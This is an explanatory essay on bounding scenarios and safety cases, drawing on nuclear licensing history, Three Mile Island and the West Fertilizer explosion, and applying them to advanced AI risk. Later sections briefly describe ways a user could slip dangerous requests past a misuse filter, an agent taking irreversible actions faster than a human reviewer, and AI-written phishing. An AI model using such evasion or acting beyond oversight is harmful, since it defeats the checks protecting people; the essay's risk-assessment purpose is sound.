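# Bounding scenarios for severe AI incidents when the hazards are poorly known

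## What a bounding scenario is and the argument it supports

A bounding scenario is a severe accident that analysts study in place of many others because they take it to be at least as bad as any of those in every respect that matters. If a system can withstand the bounding scenario, they presume it can withstand the others too. The method comes from nuclear and chemical safety, where analysts can usually list what might escape, how, and how often. Researchers now propose similar arguments for advanced artificial intelligence (AI), where all three are uncertain.

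An operator has a tank that holds 1,000 cubic metres of fuel oil, near a river, in a yard with 800 square metres of open ground. A valve might leak, a pipe might corrode, or a lorry might back into the tank. The operator could work out how much oil would escape in each case, but it is easier to assume that the tank is full and loses everything, which also avoids having to estimate how often each accident happens. Spread over the yard, the oil would stand 1.25 metres deep, so a wall somewhat higher than that, with an allowance for rain, should hold the whole spill and every smaller one.

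The oil is the *hazard*, a source of possible harm. The *hazard inventory* is the type and amount of each hazard present, here 1,000 cubic metres of oil. A *release pathway* is the sequence of steps by which a hazard gets past the safeguards and causes harm, here from a cracked pipe across the yard, over the wall and into the river. Its *frequency* is how often analysts expect the sequence to happen, normally per year, so 10⁻⁶ per year means about one chance in a million each year. A *severe outcome* is harm above a stated limit. For the tank, the limit might be any oil in the river, while for a reactor or an AI system it might be a number of deaths. The wall is a *credited safeguard*, which means the analyst relies on it to work. An *unmitigated analysis* estimates the harm with no safeguards working.

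A bounding scenario is usually one part of a *safety case*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in its setting. Its four components are simple in the tank example. The scope is this tank, holding only oil. The objective is that no oil reaches the river, the argument is the calculation of depth, and the evidence is the tank's drawings and some test of the wall. Reviewers presume the system is unsafe until the case persuades them otherwise.

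### From the worst conceivable accident to the design-basis accident

The method developed in the United States in the late 1950s, when the government had to license nuclear power reactors before anyone had much experience running them. A 1954 law had opened the field to private companies and required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to promote the new industry and to protect the public from it. Because there was so little experience to draw on, the AEC judged applications one at a time, as Walker (2000) recounts in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999*. The chairman of its outside expert panel told Congress in 1956 that determining that the hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment".

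Congress was meanwhile preparing a law on insurance against reactor accidents, and its atomic energy committee asked how bad such an accident could be. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) answered in 1957 with *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, better known as WASH-740. For the worst case, analysts at Brookhaven National Laboratory assumed that a reactor with a thermal power of 500 megawatts lost its coolant, the emergency cooling failed, the core melted, the containment building failed, and half of the core's fission products (the radioactive remains of split atoms) escaped into the open air. They estimated that this would cause 3,400 early deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion of damage in the money of the time. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over licensing from the AEC, says in its training text *Reactor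 Safety Course (R-800)* that these assumptions proved extremely pessimistic.

Regulators had a detailed estimate of the harm but hardly any knowledge of how often to expect it. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* reports that the AEC polled experts and arrived at a frequency of about 10⁻⁶ per reactor per year, while conceding that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude" of the figure. Congress settled on $560 million of insurance per accident, 8 per cent of the damage estimated in WASH-740. Walker writes that the senator behind the bill chose the government's share of $500 million rather arbitrarily.

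The AEC could not base licensing on the WASH-740 accident, a meltdown with no containment. If every reactor had to protect its neighbours from that, only sites hundreds of miles from any town would have qualified, and commercial nuclear power would have ended. The AEC also could not approve any site just because the designer promised equipment against every possible accident, since the designer would have to overlook nothing and the equipment could never fail. According to the NRC course, the AEC proposed a compromise in 1959, the *maximum credible accident*, which was the worst accident that experts judged could really happen.

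The argument depended heavily on which accidents counted as "credible". Engineers knew that the steel vessel around the reactor core might burst and breach the containment. They excluded that accident as not credible, although they had no operating record from which to estimate how rare it was.

When the AEC issued its siting rule in 1962 it dropped the phrase and kept the idea. The applicant had to assume an accident at least as hazardous as any credible one, which in practice meant that much of the core melted. The calculation then ran in steps:

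- All of the core's noble gases, half of its halogens (such as iodine) and 1 per cent of its particulates enter the containment building at once.
- The building holds, and leaks at the rate for which its designers built it.
- A person stands for two hours at the edge of the land that the plant's owner controls. That person's dose may not exceed 25 rem to the whole body or 300 rem to the thyroid (the rem is a unit of radiation dose).

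If the calculated dose was too high, the owner needed more land or better safeguards. The assumed accident determined how much empty land a reactor needed around it, much as the spill determined the height of the wall around the tank. In 1960 the AEC's advisory panel had wanted a stricter test, which required that no one in the nearest large town receive a lethal dose even if the containment failed. The final rule replaced that test with a minimum distance.

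The calculation could still count against a proposed plant. In 1962 a utility applied to build two reactors at Ravenswood, in the middle of New York City. AEC staff calculated that, even with every safeguard operating, the containment would have to leak no more than about a ten-thousandth of a cubic foot per minute. Both the staff and the advisory panel doubted that anyone could build a containment that tight. The utility withdrew its application the following year, citing cheaper power from Labrador, though Walker considers local protest a vital factor.

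Over the following years the single accident grew into a set of *design-basis accidents*, postulated accidents that a plant must withstand without exceeding the dose limits. Applicants sort the events that could start these accidents into eight groups, including loss of coolant and failures in controlling the nuclear reaction, and analyse in detail the accidents that bound the doses in each group. For American reactors, the highest dose generally comes from a clean break in the largest coolant pipe, with water pouring from both ends.

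### Deterministic and probabilistic analysis

Safety engineers call this approach *deterministic*. They pick a few scenarios, make pessimistic assumptions about each, and check whether the result passes or fails. For the large pipe break, the NRC course lists a reactor running at 102 per cent of full power, a simultaneous loss of outside electricity, and the failure of the single piece of equipment whose loss would do the most damage. Engineers also assume that the heat left in the fuel is a fifth above the best estimate, and that the weather is worse for people nearby than it would be about 95 per cent of the time.

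With all these assumptions, a typical calculation gives a whole-body dose of 3 rem at the site boundary, against the limit of 25. A realistic estimate for the same break, with the emergency cooling working as it should, is 0.008 rem, several hundred times lower. The gap gives the engineer a large margin for error, but only in the quantities that the calculation contains. An accident in which two independent pumps fail, when the analyst allowed for only one failure, may not be covered at all.

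*Probabilistic* analysis starts from many scenarios and gives each a frequency. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) traces this approach to a definition of risk with three parts: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. If scenario *i* has frequency *fᵢ* and causes harm *cᵢ*, the expected harm per year is the sum of *fᵢ* × *cᵢ* over all scenarios. Regulators often care more about the frequency of harm above some level *L*, which is the sum of *fᵢ* over the scenarios where *cᵢ* is greater than *L*.

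The AEC began the first large study of this kind for reactors in 1972, under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His team examined two plants using event trees, which start from a fault and branch at each safeguard according to whether it works, and fault trees, which trace the failure of a safeguard back to the failures of its parts. They multiplied along the branches to estimate the frequencies of thousands of accident sequences. The final report, the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, put the frequency of a core melt at about 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor per year. In 1971 the AEC's staff had put it at 10⁻⁸, 5,000 times lower, which suggests that earlier judgments of what was "not credible" had been unreliable.

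The study also found that small leaks and ordinary disturbances were more likely to melt the core than the large pipe break on which licensing had concentrated. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 confirmed the importance of small leaks. The accident with the largest calculated dose therefore need not contribute the most to the risk, though the pipe break could still be the right scenario for sizing a containment building.

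Probabilistic analysis is also limited, because it can include only the scenarios that somebody has thought of. A review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis reported in 1978 that it could not tell whether the study's core-melt figure was too high or too low, but was certain that the study had understated the uncertainty. The panel thought the figure might be too low partly because it doubted that the analysis was complete and because the study had dealt poorly with single causes that disable several safeguards together. It still thought the method was sound. Touzet and colleagues compared five fields (nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations) and found that all five mix the two kinds of analysis.

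### The argument in five premises

Behind every bounding scenario, whether for a tank or a reactor, stands the same argument:

1. The hazards that the analysts considered include, or stand in for, every hazard that could cause a severe outcome.
2. The chosen scenario covers the others in its group, which means that it is at least as severe and puts at least as heavy a demand on every credited safeguard.
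3. The assumptions about release (how much escapes, how fast and by what route) are at least as bad as reality.
4. With the credited safeguards working, the harm in the chosen scenario stays within the limit.
5. Whatever the analysts left out is rare enough to leave out.

Conclusion: severe risk is bounded.

The premises do different jobs. If premises 1 to 4 are true, no scenario in any of the groups can do more harm than the limit *L*. A severe outcome can then come only from something that the analysts left out, so

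frequency of harm above *L* ≤ sum of the frequencies of the scenarios left out.

Premise 5 adds that this sum is small. Even the most deterministic argument therefore depends on a claim about frequency, whether or not anyone puts a number on it. The scenarios left out must also include those in which a credited safeguard fails. The WASH-740 accident is roughly the 1962 siting accident without containment, so the 1962 calculation was only as good as the belief that containment would almost never fail.

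Any one of the five premises can fail while the others hold. The list of hazards is too short if the oil gives off poisonous fumes, which drift over a wall of any height. A slow leak does not cover a burst, because a bursting tank can throw a wave over a wall that would have held the same oil if it had leaked slowly. More than 1,000 cubic metres will come out if a delivery pump is still running when the tank splits. Someone may have left open the drain that lets rainwater through the wall. An earthquake that both breaks the tank and cracks the wall may be more common than the operator supposed.

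Reactor licensing had a failure of this sort that went unnoticed for years. The 1962 calculation assumed that radioactive material from a melted core filled the containment building and that the building stayed intact. Until 1966 the AEC treated the building as an independent barrier that should hold even if the core melted. Brookhaven's staff then reworked WASH-740 for a larger reactor of 3,200 megawatts and estimated that, within several hours, the heat still coming from the fission products would melt the core through the bottom of its vessel, and perhaps through the concrete floor. Engineers called this the "China syndrome". Escape through the soil would probably not have killed anyone off the site, but later work found ways for a melted core to break the building above ground, which would be much worse.

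The siting accident had included a pessimistic quantity of radioactive material but left out the heat that came with it. Premise 4 had therefore relied on a safeguard that the accident itself could destroy, and assuming an even larger quantity would not have exposed the problem. The NRC course reports that when the advisory panel asked the two main manufacturers for a containment that would survive a melted core, General Electric said this was not feasible for its design, while Westinghouse thought a device to catch the molten core might work. The panel concluded that such safeguards would be very difficult to design with the knowledge of the day, and regulators focused instead on preventing the core from melting.

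Each premise is harder to support for a general-purpose AI model, one that many people can put to almost any task, than for a tank. Nobody can list all of a model's dangerous capabilities the way a delivery note lists a tank's contents, because developers fit the model to data and have no blueprint of its internal logic, as Touzet and colleagues point out (premise 1). Oil spills can be ranked by volume, but help with a cyberattack and help with a biological weapon differ in kind and call for different safeguards, so it is not obvious that either could cover the other (premise 2). A tank cannot hold more than its volume, while a model can become more capable after its release through better prompting, further training, or "scaffolding", software that lets it use tools and work through many steps. The specimen safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch includes a buffer for a year of expected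 gains from prompting and scaffolding, and requires a new case once developments have used up the buffer. But the size of the buffer is a forecast, and scores on capability tests are only a proxy for the hazard (premise 3). An engineer can calculate the strength of a concrete wall, but a model's safeguards may include its own training and a second AI system that watches for misuse. Such systems are opaque, which makes firm guarantees difficult, especially when a determined user is searching for a gap (premise 4). Engineers can estimate how often tanks fail from a long record of failures. The same specimen treats as unacceptable a chance of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths, and advanced AI has no operating history that could come near to confirming a number so small (premise 5).

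## When one scenario covers another

According to premise 2, the chosen scenario covers the others in its group. This is easy to check for slow leaks of different sizes. It is harder to check for a slow leak of 1,000 cubic metres of oil and a burst that releases 600, because the leak spills more oil but only the burst sends a wave against the wall.

To test for covering, an analyst describes each scenario by a short list of numbers. One is the harm *h* that the scenario would do with no safeguards working. The others are the demands *d₁*, *d₂*, …, *dₙ* that it puts on the *n* credited safeguards, where a higher number means a harder job for that safeguard. Scenario A covers scenario B if

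*h*(A) ≥ *h*(B), and *dᵢ*(A) ≥ *dᵢ*(B) for every credited safeguard *i*.

If B is worse on even one of these counts, A does not cover it, however much worse A is on the rest.

Suppose engineers have shown that every safeguard works in scenario A. If A covers B, then B's potential harm is no greater than A's and B puts no heavier demand on any safeguard, so the safeguards should all work in B too. This assumes that a safeguard able to cope with a heavy demand can also cope with a lighter one, which depends on how the analyst measures demand. A sprinkler that opens at 68 °C will respond to a blaze, but a smouldering fire can fill a building with smoke without heating the ceiling to that temperature. An analyst who ranks fires by heat will wrongly treat the smouldering fire as the easier one for this sprinkler. To measure demand properly, the analyst has to know how the safeguard fails.

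Covering is what mathematicians call a *partial order*. If A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C, but for some pairs, neither scenario covers the other. The same happens when people are ranked by height and weight together, because a tall thin person and a short heavy one each exceed the other in one measure. Any finite list of scenarios has at least one with nothing strictly worse than it on the list. If there are several, no single scenario covers the whole list. One will still be the most damaging, and it is easy to mistake that one for a scenario that covers all the others.

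### An example with three scenarios

The numbers in this example are invented. A company runs several hundred pumping stations and worries about sabotage. It relies on repair crews and on a manager who must approve sending them out. The crews' job is harder when an attacker hits more stations at once, and the manager's is harder when there is less warning. The company has thought of scenarios A, B and C. The last row of the table takes the worst value from each column.

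| Scenario | Total damage with no safeguards | Stations hit at once | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 units | 1 | 48 hours |
| B | 40 units | 300 | 48 hours |
| C | 10 units | 1 | 5 minutes |
| Composite | 100 units | 300 | 5 minutes |

Scenario A does by far the most damage, but it does not cover B, which hits more stations, or C, which gives less warning. B and C do not cover each other either.

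Suppose the company will tolerate 5 units of damage and plans only for A, the scenario that looked worst. It hires enough crews to protect 10 stations at once and lets the manager take up to a day to approve a call-out. In A, the crews arrive in time and prevent the damage. In B, they save 10 of the 300 stations, and if the damage is evenly spread, the other 290 suffer about 39 units of damage. In C, the approval comes too late and the company suffers all 10 units of damage. The damage in both B and C exceeds the 5 units the company will tolerate.

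One remedy is to use several bounding scenarios and check the plan against each of A, B and C. Each is an accident that could happen, so engineers can picture it and staff can rehearse it. But the number of scenarios can grow quickly with the number of counts. Even if analysts rate every count only as low or high, 3 counts allow up to 3 scenarios of which none covers another, 6 counts allow up to 20, and 10 counts allow up to 252. The limit is the number of ways to choose half of the counts, rounded down. A real list may be much shorter, but an analyst cannot assume that in advance.

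Several scenarios together can also fail to cover another. Suppose scenario D does 30 units of damage at 200 stations with 30 minutes' warning. A and C hit too few stations to cover it, and B gives too much warning. The company might have passed the test for B by using the two days to bring in crews from other regions, and the test for C by keeping one crew on standby. Neither arrangement would be much help in D.

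The alternative is the *composite scenario* in the last row. It covers A, B, C and D, along with anything else that is no worse on these three counts, and the company needs only one analysis. To pass it, however, the company would need crews for 300 stations on standby day and night, for an attack that perhaps nobody could carry out. If no affordable design can pass, the regulator has to refuse permission or relax one of the values, and relaxing a value reopens the old argument about which accidents are credible. A composite also covers only the counts in the table, so this one would not cover an attack that jams the crews' radios.

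Reactor engineers combine a large pipe break with a power cut and an equipment failure to cover one kind of accident, and they analyse other kinds separately. This keeps the number of analyses manageable, but it depends on a judgment about which events might happen together.

### Other kinds of severe scenario

Planners in other fields also use severe scenarios, and readers can easily infer more from them than their makers intended. A *representative scenario* is a typical member of a group, used to estimate the group's average outcome. Some members of the group will be worse, so those who can survive the representative scenario may not survive the others.

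A *worst conceivable scenario* is the most harmful one anyone can describe, such as the WASH-740 meltdown with no containment. It sets an upper limit on the harm people have imagined, but often no design could withstand it, so it cannot be used to tell good designs from bad ones. It also may not be the hardest case for every safeguard. If nobody could imagine more than 100 units of damage at the pumping stations, A would be the worst conceivable scenario, but preparing for A would still leave the company unprepared for C.

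British government planners use a *reasonable worst case*, a severe but plausible version of an emergency, to decide, for instance, how many hospital beds to prepare for a pandemic. The government's National Risk Register, which Touzet and colleagues give as an example of scoring by rough categories, plots such emergencies on a grid of impact against likelihood. Planners exclude very unlikely variants, accepting that something worse could happen. Calling a case "reasonable" therefore involves a judgment about frequency, which a bounding argument would have to defend separately under premise 5.

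In a *stress test*, a banking regulator sets a hypothetical crisis, such as a deep recession with falling house prices, and each bank calculates whether it would still have enough capital at the end. A bank that passes can survive that crisis but may not survive a different one. For example, a bank that could get through a recession in which interest rates fall might fail if they rose sharply. To use the stress test as a bounding argument, the regulator would have to show that the chosen crisis is at least as hard on every part of the bank as the crises the test leaves out.

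The design-basis accident, which regulators require engineers to design for, is the closest concept to a bounding scenario. But regulators can choose one without showing that it covers the accidents they left out, so someone has to check that separately.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in an accident much smaller than the one its licensing had focused on. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), chaired by John Kemeny, traced the problem to the natural tendency of regulators and companies to ask what the worst equipment failure could be. They had studied the break of a huge coolant pipe in great detail, and had come to believe that if they could control a large break, they did not need to analyse "less important" accidents.

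A large break loses water faster than a small one and demands more of the emergency pumps. But it happens so fast that only automatic equipment can respond, so designers had automated the response. A small break was harder for the operators because it could develop over hours, and they had to work out what was happening and choose what to do.

In the accident, a relief valve at the top of the pressurizer, the tank that controls the pressure of the cooling water, opened correctly when the pressure rose and then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that a signal had been sent to close the valve. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, and water kept escaping for more than two hours. The emergency pumps started automatically, as designed. But the operators were used to keeping the water in the pressurizer at a set level, and they feared that the whole system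 was filling up, so they cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The water then fell below the top of the core for long periods, which severely damaged the core. The President's Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the pumps alone.

The pumps could have met the demand, but the safety analysis had paid little attention to the operators who could turn them off. Roger Mattson, a senior safety official at the NRC, testified that engineers had thought of the operator as "a force for good", so that ignoring him seemed a pessimistic assumption. The assumption was actually optimistic, because operators could also do harm.

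Training was limited in the same way. Applicants for a licence had to analyse only single failures, and the courses for operators also covered only single failures. The training simulator could not reproduce a rising water level in the pressurizer together with falling pressure, the combination the operators saw that morning while more than 100 alarms went off.

The small break was also physically worse. During licensing, the utility said, and the NRC agreed, that hydrogen in the containment building would stay insignificant for weeks after a large break. In the first ten hours of the accident, steam reacted with the hot metal around the fuel and produced enough hydrogen for a burn or explosion that raised the pressure in the building by 28 pounds per square inch. The President's Commission said that the emphasis on large breaks "did not cover the effects observed in a smaller accident".

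The large break did bound the dose to the public, the result that mattered most in licensing. The highest estimated dose to anyone off the site, apart from workers, was 70 millirem, about 1/350 of the 25 rem that the siting rule allowed. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* reports no detectable health effects from the radiation. The containment building worked as intended, partly thanks to the bounding scenario. But the scenario did not protect against the loss of the reactor, which the President's Commission expected to cost between $1 billion and $1.86 billion even if the owner could repair the plant.

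It is less certain that the dose limit would have held if one more thing had gone wrong. The commission's staff calculated that even after a full meltdown, the building and the rock under it would very probably have contained most of the radioactive material. But they left out operator errors during or after the melting and did not examine the doors or the openings for pipes and cables. Those omissions matter because operator error had caused most of the damage up to then.

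The large accident was also a poor guide for emergency planning. The utility had used a very serious hypothetical release to calculate that it had to plan to protect residents within two miles. During the real accident, which was much milder, the NRC considered evacuating people as far as 20 miles away. The planning zone was small because the rule covered only people who might receive 25 rem or more, which is a large dose. The President's Commission advised the government to drop the zone and plan for several kinds of accident, especially smaller and more likely ones, each with its own response.

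This accident was not hard to foresee. American plants had by then run for more than 400 reactor-years, and according to the figures in the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, an accident like it was to be expected within that time. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also interfered with the emergency pumps. That reactor was running at only 9 per cent power, and the crew closed a second valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, warned colleagues that the same event at full power could damage the core, but the company issued no new instructions to operators.

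After the accident, regulators turned to the smaller cases. Under the NRC's *Task II.K*, the agency's inspection office sent nine bulletins to operating plants between 1 April and 26 July 1979. The task called for studies of the safety systems' reliability, and for new emergency procedures and training for small breaks and losses of feedwater, the water boiled in the steam generators. The NRC's *Task I.C* covered operating procedures more broadly and led to requirements on small breaks. According to a later NRC study of human error, the agency and the industry made significant changes to control rooms, emergency procedures and training.

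On 5 April the agency told plants with Babcock & Wilcox reactors to keep at least two of the main coolant pumps running if the emergency pumps started. On 26 July, nearly four months after the accident, it told them to shut the main pumps down instead. This reversal on a basic step in handling a small break suggests how little anyone had analysed such breaks before.

### Many small harms and fast-moving agents

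An AI developer can make the same mistake by designing its safeguards around the gravest misuse it can think of. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), who specialize in the safety of critical software, see a similar narrowness in the commitments that AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. They read the commitments as concentrating on malicious users who might cause an existential catastrophe with systems that were then still hypothetical. They argue that systems that are only fairly good could also do great damage to society, even without malicious users, through unemployment, badly done work and a flood of mediocre information that leads people to distrust institutions.

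They do not estimate how large these harms would be, and a critic could reply that a framework for catastrophes may reasonably leave small harms to other laws. Under the covering test, the developer can leave the small harms out of the argument if their total stays below the limit with no safeguards. If the total exceeds the limit, the developer needs a safeguard that works on the small harms, and a safeguard against the gravest misuse may not work on them.

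In another invented example, a developer sets its limit at $500 million of damage. It relies on a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons, and on a team that can investigate 50 suspicious accounts a day. The bounding scenario is one skilled user who spends weeks trying to get help with a biological weapon. The filter stops most of the requests, the team closes the account, and the developer concludes that it has bounded the risk of misuse. Now suppose that 10,000 accounts use the same model to write persuasive messages, and each account cheats 50 people out of $2,000 each. The total loss is $1 billion. The filter doesn't block these requests, because none of the messages mentions a weapon. Even if the team could recognise every fraudulent account, it would need 200 days to investigate them all.

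AI makes scenarios like B more likely in another way, because many people use copies of the same model. Bloomfield and Rushby describe distributing updates as a hazard of any global service, and cite the 2024 CrowdStrike crash, in which a faulty update to a security program disabled computers around the world. A flaw in a new version of a model could likewise appear on the same day in every product that uses the model. A response team that could easily deal with one hospital or one bank might then have to help thousands.

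Scenario C has a counterpart involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by operating software themselves. Suppose a developer relies on a human reviewer who responds to an alarm within 20 minutes. That is quick enough for a plot that takes weeks, but an agent that takes one action a second could take 1,200 actions in that time. Some of these, such as deleting records or sending data outside the company, might be impossible to undo. The developer could have a second AI system stop the agent within seconds. The safety case would then rely on that second system, and the analyst would have to add a count for whatever makes the agent's behaviour hard for the second system to recognise.

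Published work on AI risk does not yet give analysts enough to fill in such a table. Touzet and colleagues found that existing risk scenarios tend to concentrate on a single domain, such as cyberattacks or biological threats, and usually leave out part of the chain from hazard to harm. If a scenario stops before the later safeguards, analysts cannot tell how much strain it would put on them. They also cannot compare scenarios from different domains when those scenarios use different measures.

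Whether one scenario covers another also depends on where people use the model. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that safety belongs to a system in its environment. They note that American aviation authorities certify aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and assess software only as part of a particular aeroplane. A developer that sells access to a model may not know which safeguards its customers have. If every customer requires human approval for payments, a slow fraud with large losses might cover a quick one with small losses, since the approval stops both. If one customer removes the approval step, speed matters again, and the slow fraud may no longer cover the quick one.

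### Grouping scenarios by safeguard

A defender of the method can reply that analysts need only the hardest scenario for each safeguard, not one scenario that is worst in everything. To find these, they can group scenarios by the safeguard each one challenges. B is the hardest case for the repair crews, and C is the hardest for the manager. Within each group only one number matters, so analysts can rank the scenarios and find the worst. Ten counts then need at most ten bounding scenarios, instead of as many as 252. For an AI model, one group might contain the requests that the misuse filter finds hardest to detect, and another the incidents that leave human reviewers the least time.

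If each safeguard's success depends only on its own count, passing the hardest case for each amounts to passing the composite, so engineers can save work by testing the safeguards one at a time. Grouping would also have helped before Three Mile Island. An analyst who had listed the operators as a safeguard and asked which accident would confuse them most would have had good reason to look at small breaks.

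The saving in work is smaller when safeguards depend on each other. The pumping company failed in Scenario D because its crews needed time to gather, so the number of stations and the length of the warning had to be considered together. At Three Mile Island the pumps would have passed any test of the pumps alone, but the operators turned them down. Analysts can group safeguards that affect each other and build one composite for each group. The more the safeguards interact, the closer this comes to building one composite for the whole system, with all the work that requires.

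Describing the demand on a single safeguard may also take more than one number. A user can disguise a dangerous request, write it in an unusual language, or split it into harmless-looking parts and send them from separate accounts. A filter that detects the cleverest disguise may still miss the split request. The scenarios grouped under that filter are then only partially ordered, so the analyst may again need several bounding scenarios.

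Sometimes a developer can reduce the demand directly. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how engineers define a region of operation in which a system is safe and add separate equipment to keep it there. In a nuclear plant, this means limiting quantities such as pressure, temperature and flow. A developer could restrict an agent to one consequential action a minute, so that it could take only about 20 before the reviewer in the earlier example responded. If the limit worked, the analyst could use that number without foreseeing every reason the agent might misbehave. But the limit would also slow the agent's ordinary work, and a single action might still do a lot of damage.

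Grouping by safeguard misses any scenario that challenges no safeguard. The fraud by 10,000 accounts would not appear in the weapons filter's group, because it never triggers the filter. Such scenarios need their own group, in which the harm has to stay within the limit without any safeguard. An analyst can try to add up the money lost to fraud, but there is no agreed way to compare lost jobs or a decline in trust with a number of deaths. To cover such harms, *h* would have to become several numbers, and a scenario could be the worst on one of them and mild on the others.

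## Building a scenario set from an incomplete list of hazards

Analysts can apply the covering test only to scenarios that somebody has written down. Premise 1 concerns the rest, and requires that the listed hazards include, or stand in for, every hazard that could cause a severe outcome.

The oil tank's volume limits the size of a spill, but the operator can treat that spill as the worst case only if they know that nothing else in the yard is dangerous. A fertilizer company in Texas knew roughly how much it had of everything it stored, but the worst-case scenario it filed left out the substance that destroyed the plant.

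### The West Fertilizer explosion

On 17 April 2013, a fire broke out in the West Fertilizer Company's wooden warehouse in West, Texas, a town of about 2,800 people. About 20 minutes after the fire was first reported, some 30 tons of ammonium nitrate, a common fertilizer, detonated. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016), the blast killed 12 emergency responders and three members of the public, injured more than 260 people and damaged more than 150 buildings outside the plant. Insurance-related losses came to around $230 million, and the company had $1 million of coverage.

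The plant also stored anhydrous ammonia, a toxic gas that farmers use as fertilizer, so the company had to file a risk management plan with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), including a worst case. Mother Jones' *Texas Plant May Not Have Been Inspected in Years, Despite Risks* (2013) quotes the worst case from the June 2011 plan, in which one storage tank lost all its contents as gas within ten minutes. According to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, the company expected this to kill or injure nobody. Its second-worst case was a leak from a broken hose, also with no injuries, and it answered "no" under fire or explosion risks.

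The company could leave out ammonium nitrate because the EPA's list of regulated chemicals did not include it. When the agency drew up the list in the early 1990s, it considered "reactive" substances, which can explode under some conditions. It postponed a decision on them because it lacked an adequate technical basis for estimating the harm they would do outside a plant. So ammonium nitrate stayed off the list at least partly because its effects were hard to calculate, even though its dangers were well known. Ammonium nitrate explosions at Oppau, Germany, in 1921 and at Texas City in 1947 had each killed more than 500 people.

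The EPA had later chances to correct the list. In 2002 the U.S. Chemical Safety Board identified 167 earlier accidents involving reactive chemicals and asked the EPA to extend its rule to such chemicals, but the agency had not done so by the time of the explosion. In 2012 the company told local emergency planners, on a different form, that it had up to 270 tons of ammonium nitrate, but the board found no sign that anyone planned for an accident with it. Ten years after the explosion, the EPA had still only promised to evaluate whether to add ammonium nitrate to the list, according to the board's *Status Change Summary* (2023).

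The ammonia scenario was pessimistic, as a bounding scenario should be, with a full tank, a total loss and a fast release. But a scenario drawn from an incomplete list bounds only the hazards on that list, however pessimistic it is. Doubling the amount of ammonia would have made the scenario more pessimistic but no more useful, because the missing hazard was a different substance that did its damage by blast.

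The omission undermined even the scenario for ammonia, the one hazard the company had analysed. The plant had two ammonia tanks just south of the warehouse, and in the company's worst-case scenario, only one of them emptied. The explosion damaged both tanks, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board warned that a stronger force could have released their contents into the town and caused more deaths. A blast that broke both tanks at once would have been worse than the company's worst case.

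A safeguard against a listed hazard sometimes also works against an unlisted one. The board thought an immediate evacuation would probably have reduced deaths and injuries, and people can flee a gas cloud or an explosion by the same roads. If the company had predicted that its worst case would kill people in the town, the town might have rehearsed an evacuation. But nobody can rely on this in advance, because to show that an evacuation plan also covers an unlisted hazard, an analyst would first have to think of that hazard and ask how much warning it gives.

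### Why a model's capabilities are harder to list

Developers have to test a model to find out what it can do. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out that tests can establish only a lower bound on a model's capabilities. If testers fail to elicit a capability, the model may lack it, or the testers may not have found the right method. Wisakanto and colleagues expect testers to underestimate a model's capabilities more often than not.

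Suppose testers give a model 50 hacking exercises. It solves 12 from a plain prompt, 19 when the testers let it run programs, and 27 when they also let it make several attempts. Each result shows that the model can solve at least that many, and a fourth method might bring the number to 35. Successful tests therefore don't provide the upper limit that Premise 1 needs. If the model solves all 50, the testers know even less about its limits, because the exercises can't measure ability beyond what is needed to solve them all.

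A model's abilities also depend on what people connect it to, whereas a tank of fuel oil holds the same fuel whatever hose is attached. A model that can write a working attack program cannot launch it without some connection to the target, but a customer might add that connection in an afternoon. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) therefore covers whole AI systems, including tools, interfaces and scaffolding, rather than the model alone.

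Further training can also put a list out of date. Because capabilities combine, even a complete list of 30 would leave analysts with 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three to consider. Most combinations would be harmless, but analysts would need a way to tell which.

The EPA's reason for postponing its decision on reactive chemicals suggests which hazards an AI developer's list is likely to omit. Developers can easily include hazards they have a good test for, such as skill at hacking exercises, but it is easier to put off a hazard that nobody knows how to measure, such as the effect of millions of persuasive conversations on an election.

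### A taxonomy in place of an inventory

Wisakanto and colleagues concede that nobody can enumerate all the ways in which AI could cause harm. They offer assessors a structured set of headings to search under. The four broadest are:

- *capabilities*, or what the system can do, such as planning;
- *domain knowledge*, such as knowledge of biology or of flaws in software;
- *affordances*, the inputs, settings and surroundings that let the system act, including access that nobody intended to give it;
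- *impact domains*, where the harm falls, whether on individuals, society or the natural world.

These divide into three levels of narrower headings, and then into individual hazards. The assessors work through the headings one at a time. They imagine that one item, such as the system's knowledge of psychology, rises to the highest level plausible for that system while everything else stays fixed, and ask what new harm becomes possible. They consider what could go wrong if the system did its task very well, or if it did the task badly. Then they look for pairs of items that are worse together.

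Assessors can borrow ideas from older catalogues. Wisakanto and colleagues take phishing, the use of deceptive messages to obtain passwords or other access, from a public catalogue of hackers' techniques. Viewed in terms of psychology, phishing becomes an AI system that writes a different deceptive message for each victim. An assessor might then ask what happens if the system also has an email account, which is an affordance, and can send the messages itself. Considering poor performance might instead suggest a system that should warn employees about phishing but tells them that a fraudulent message is safe.

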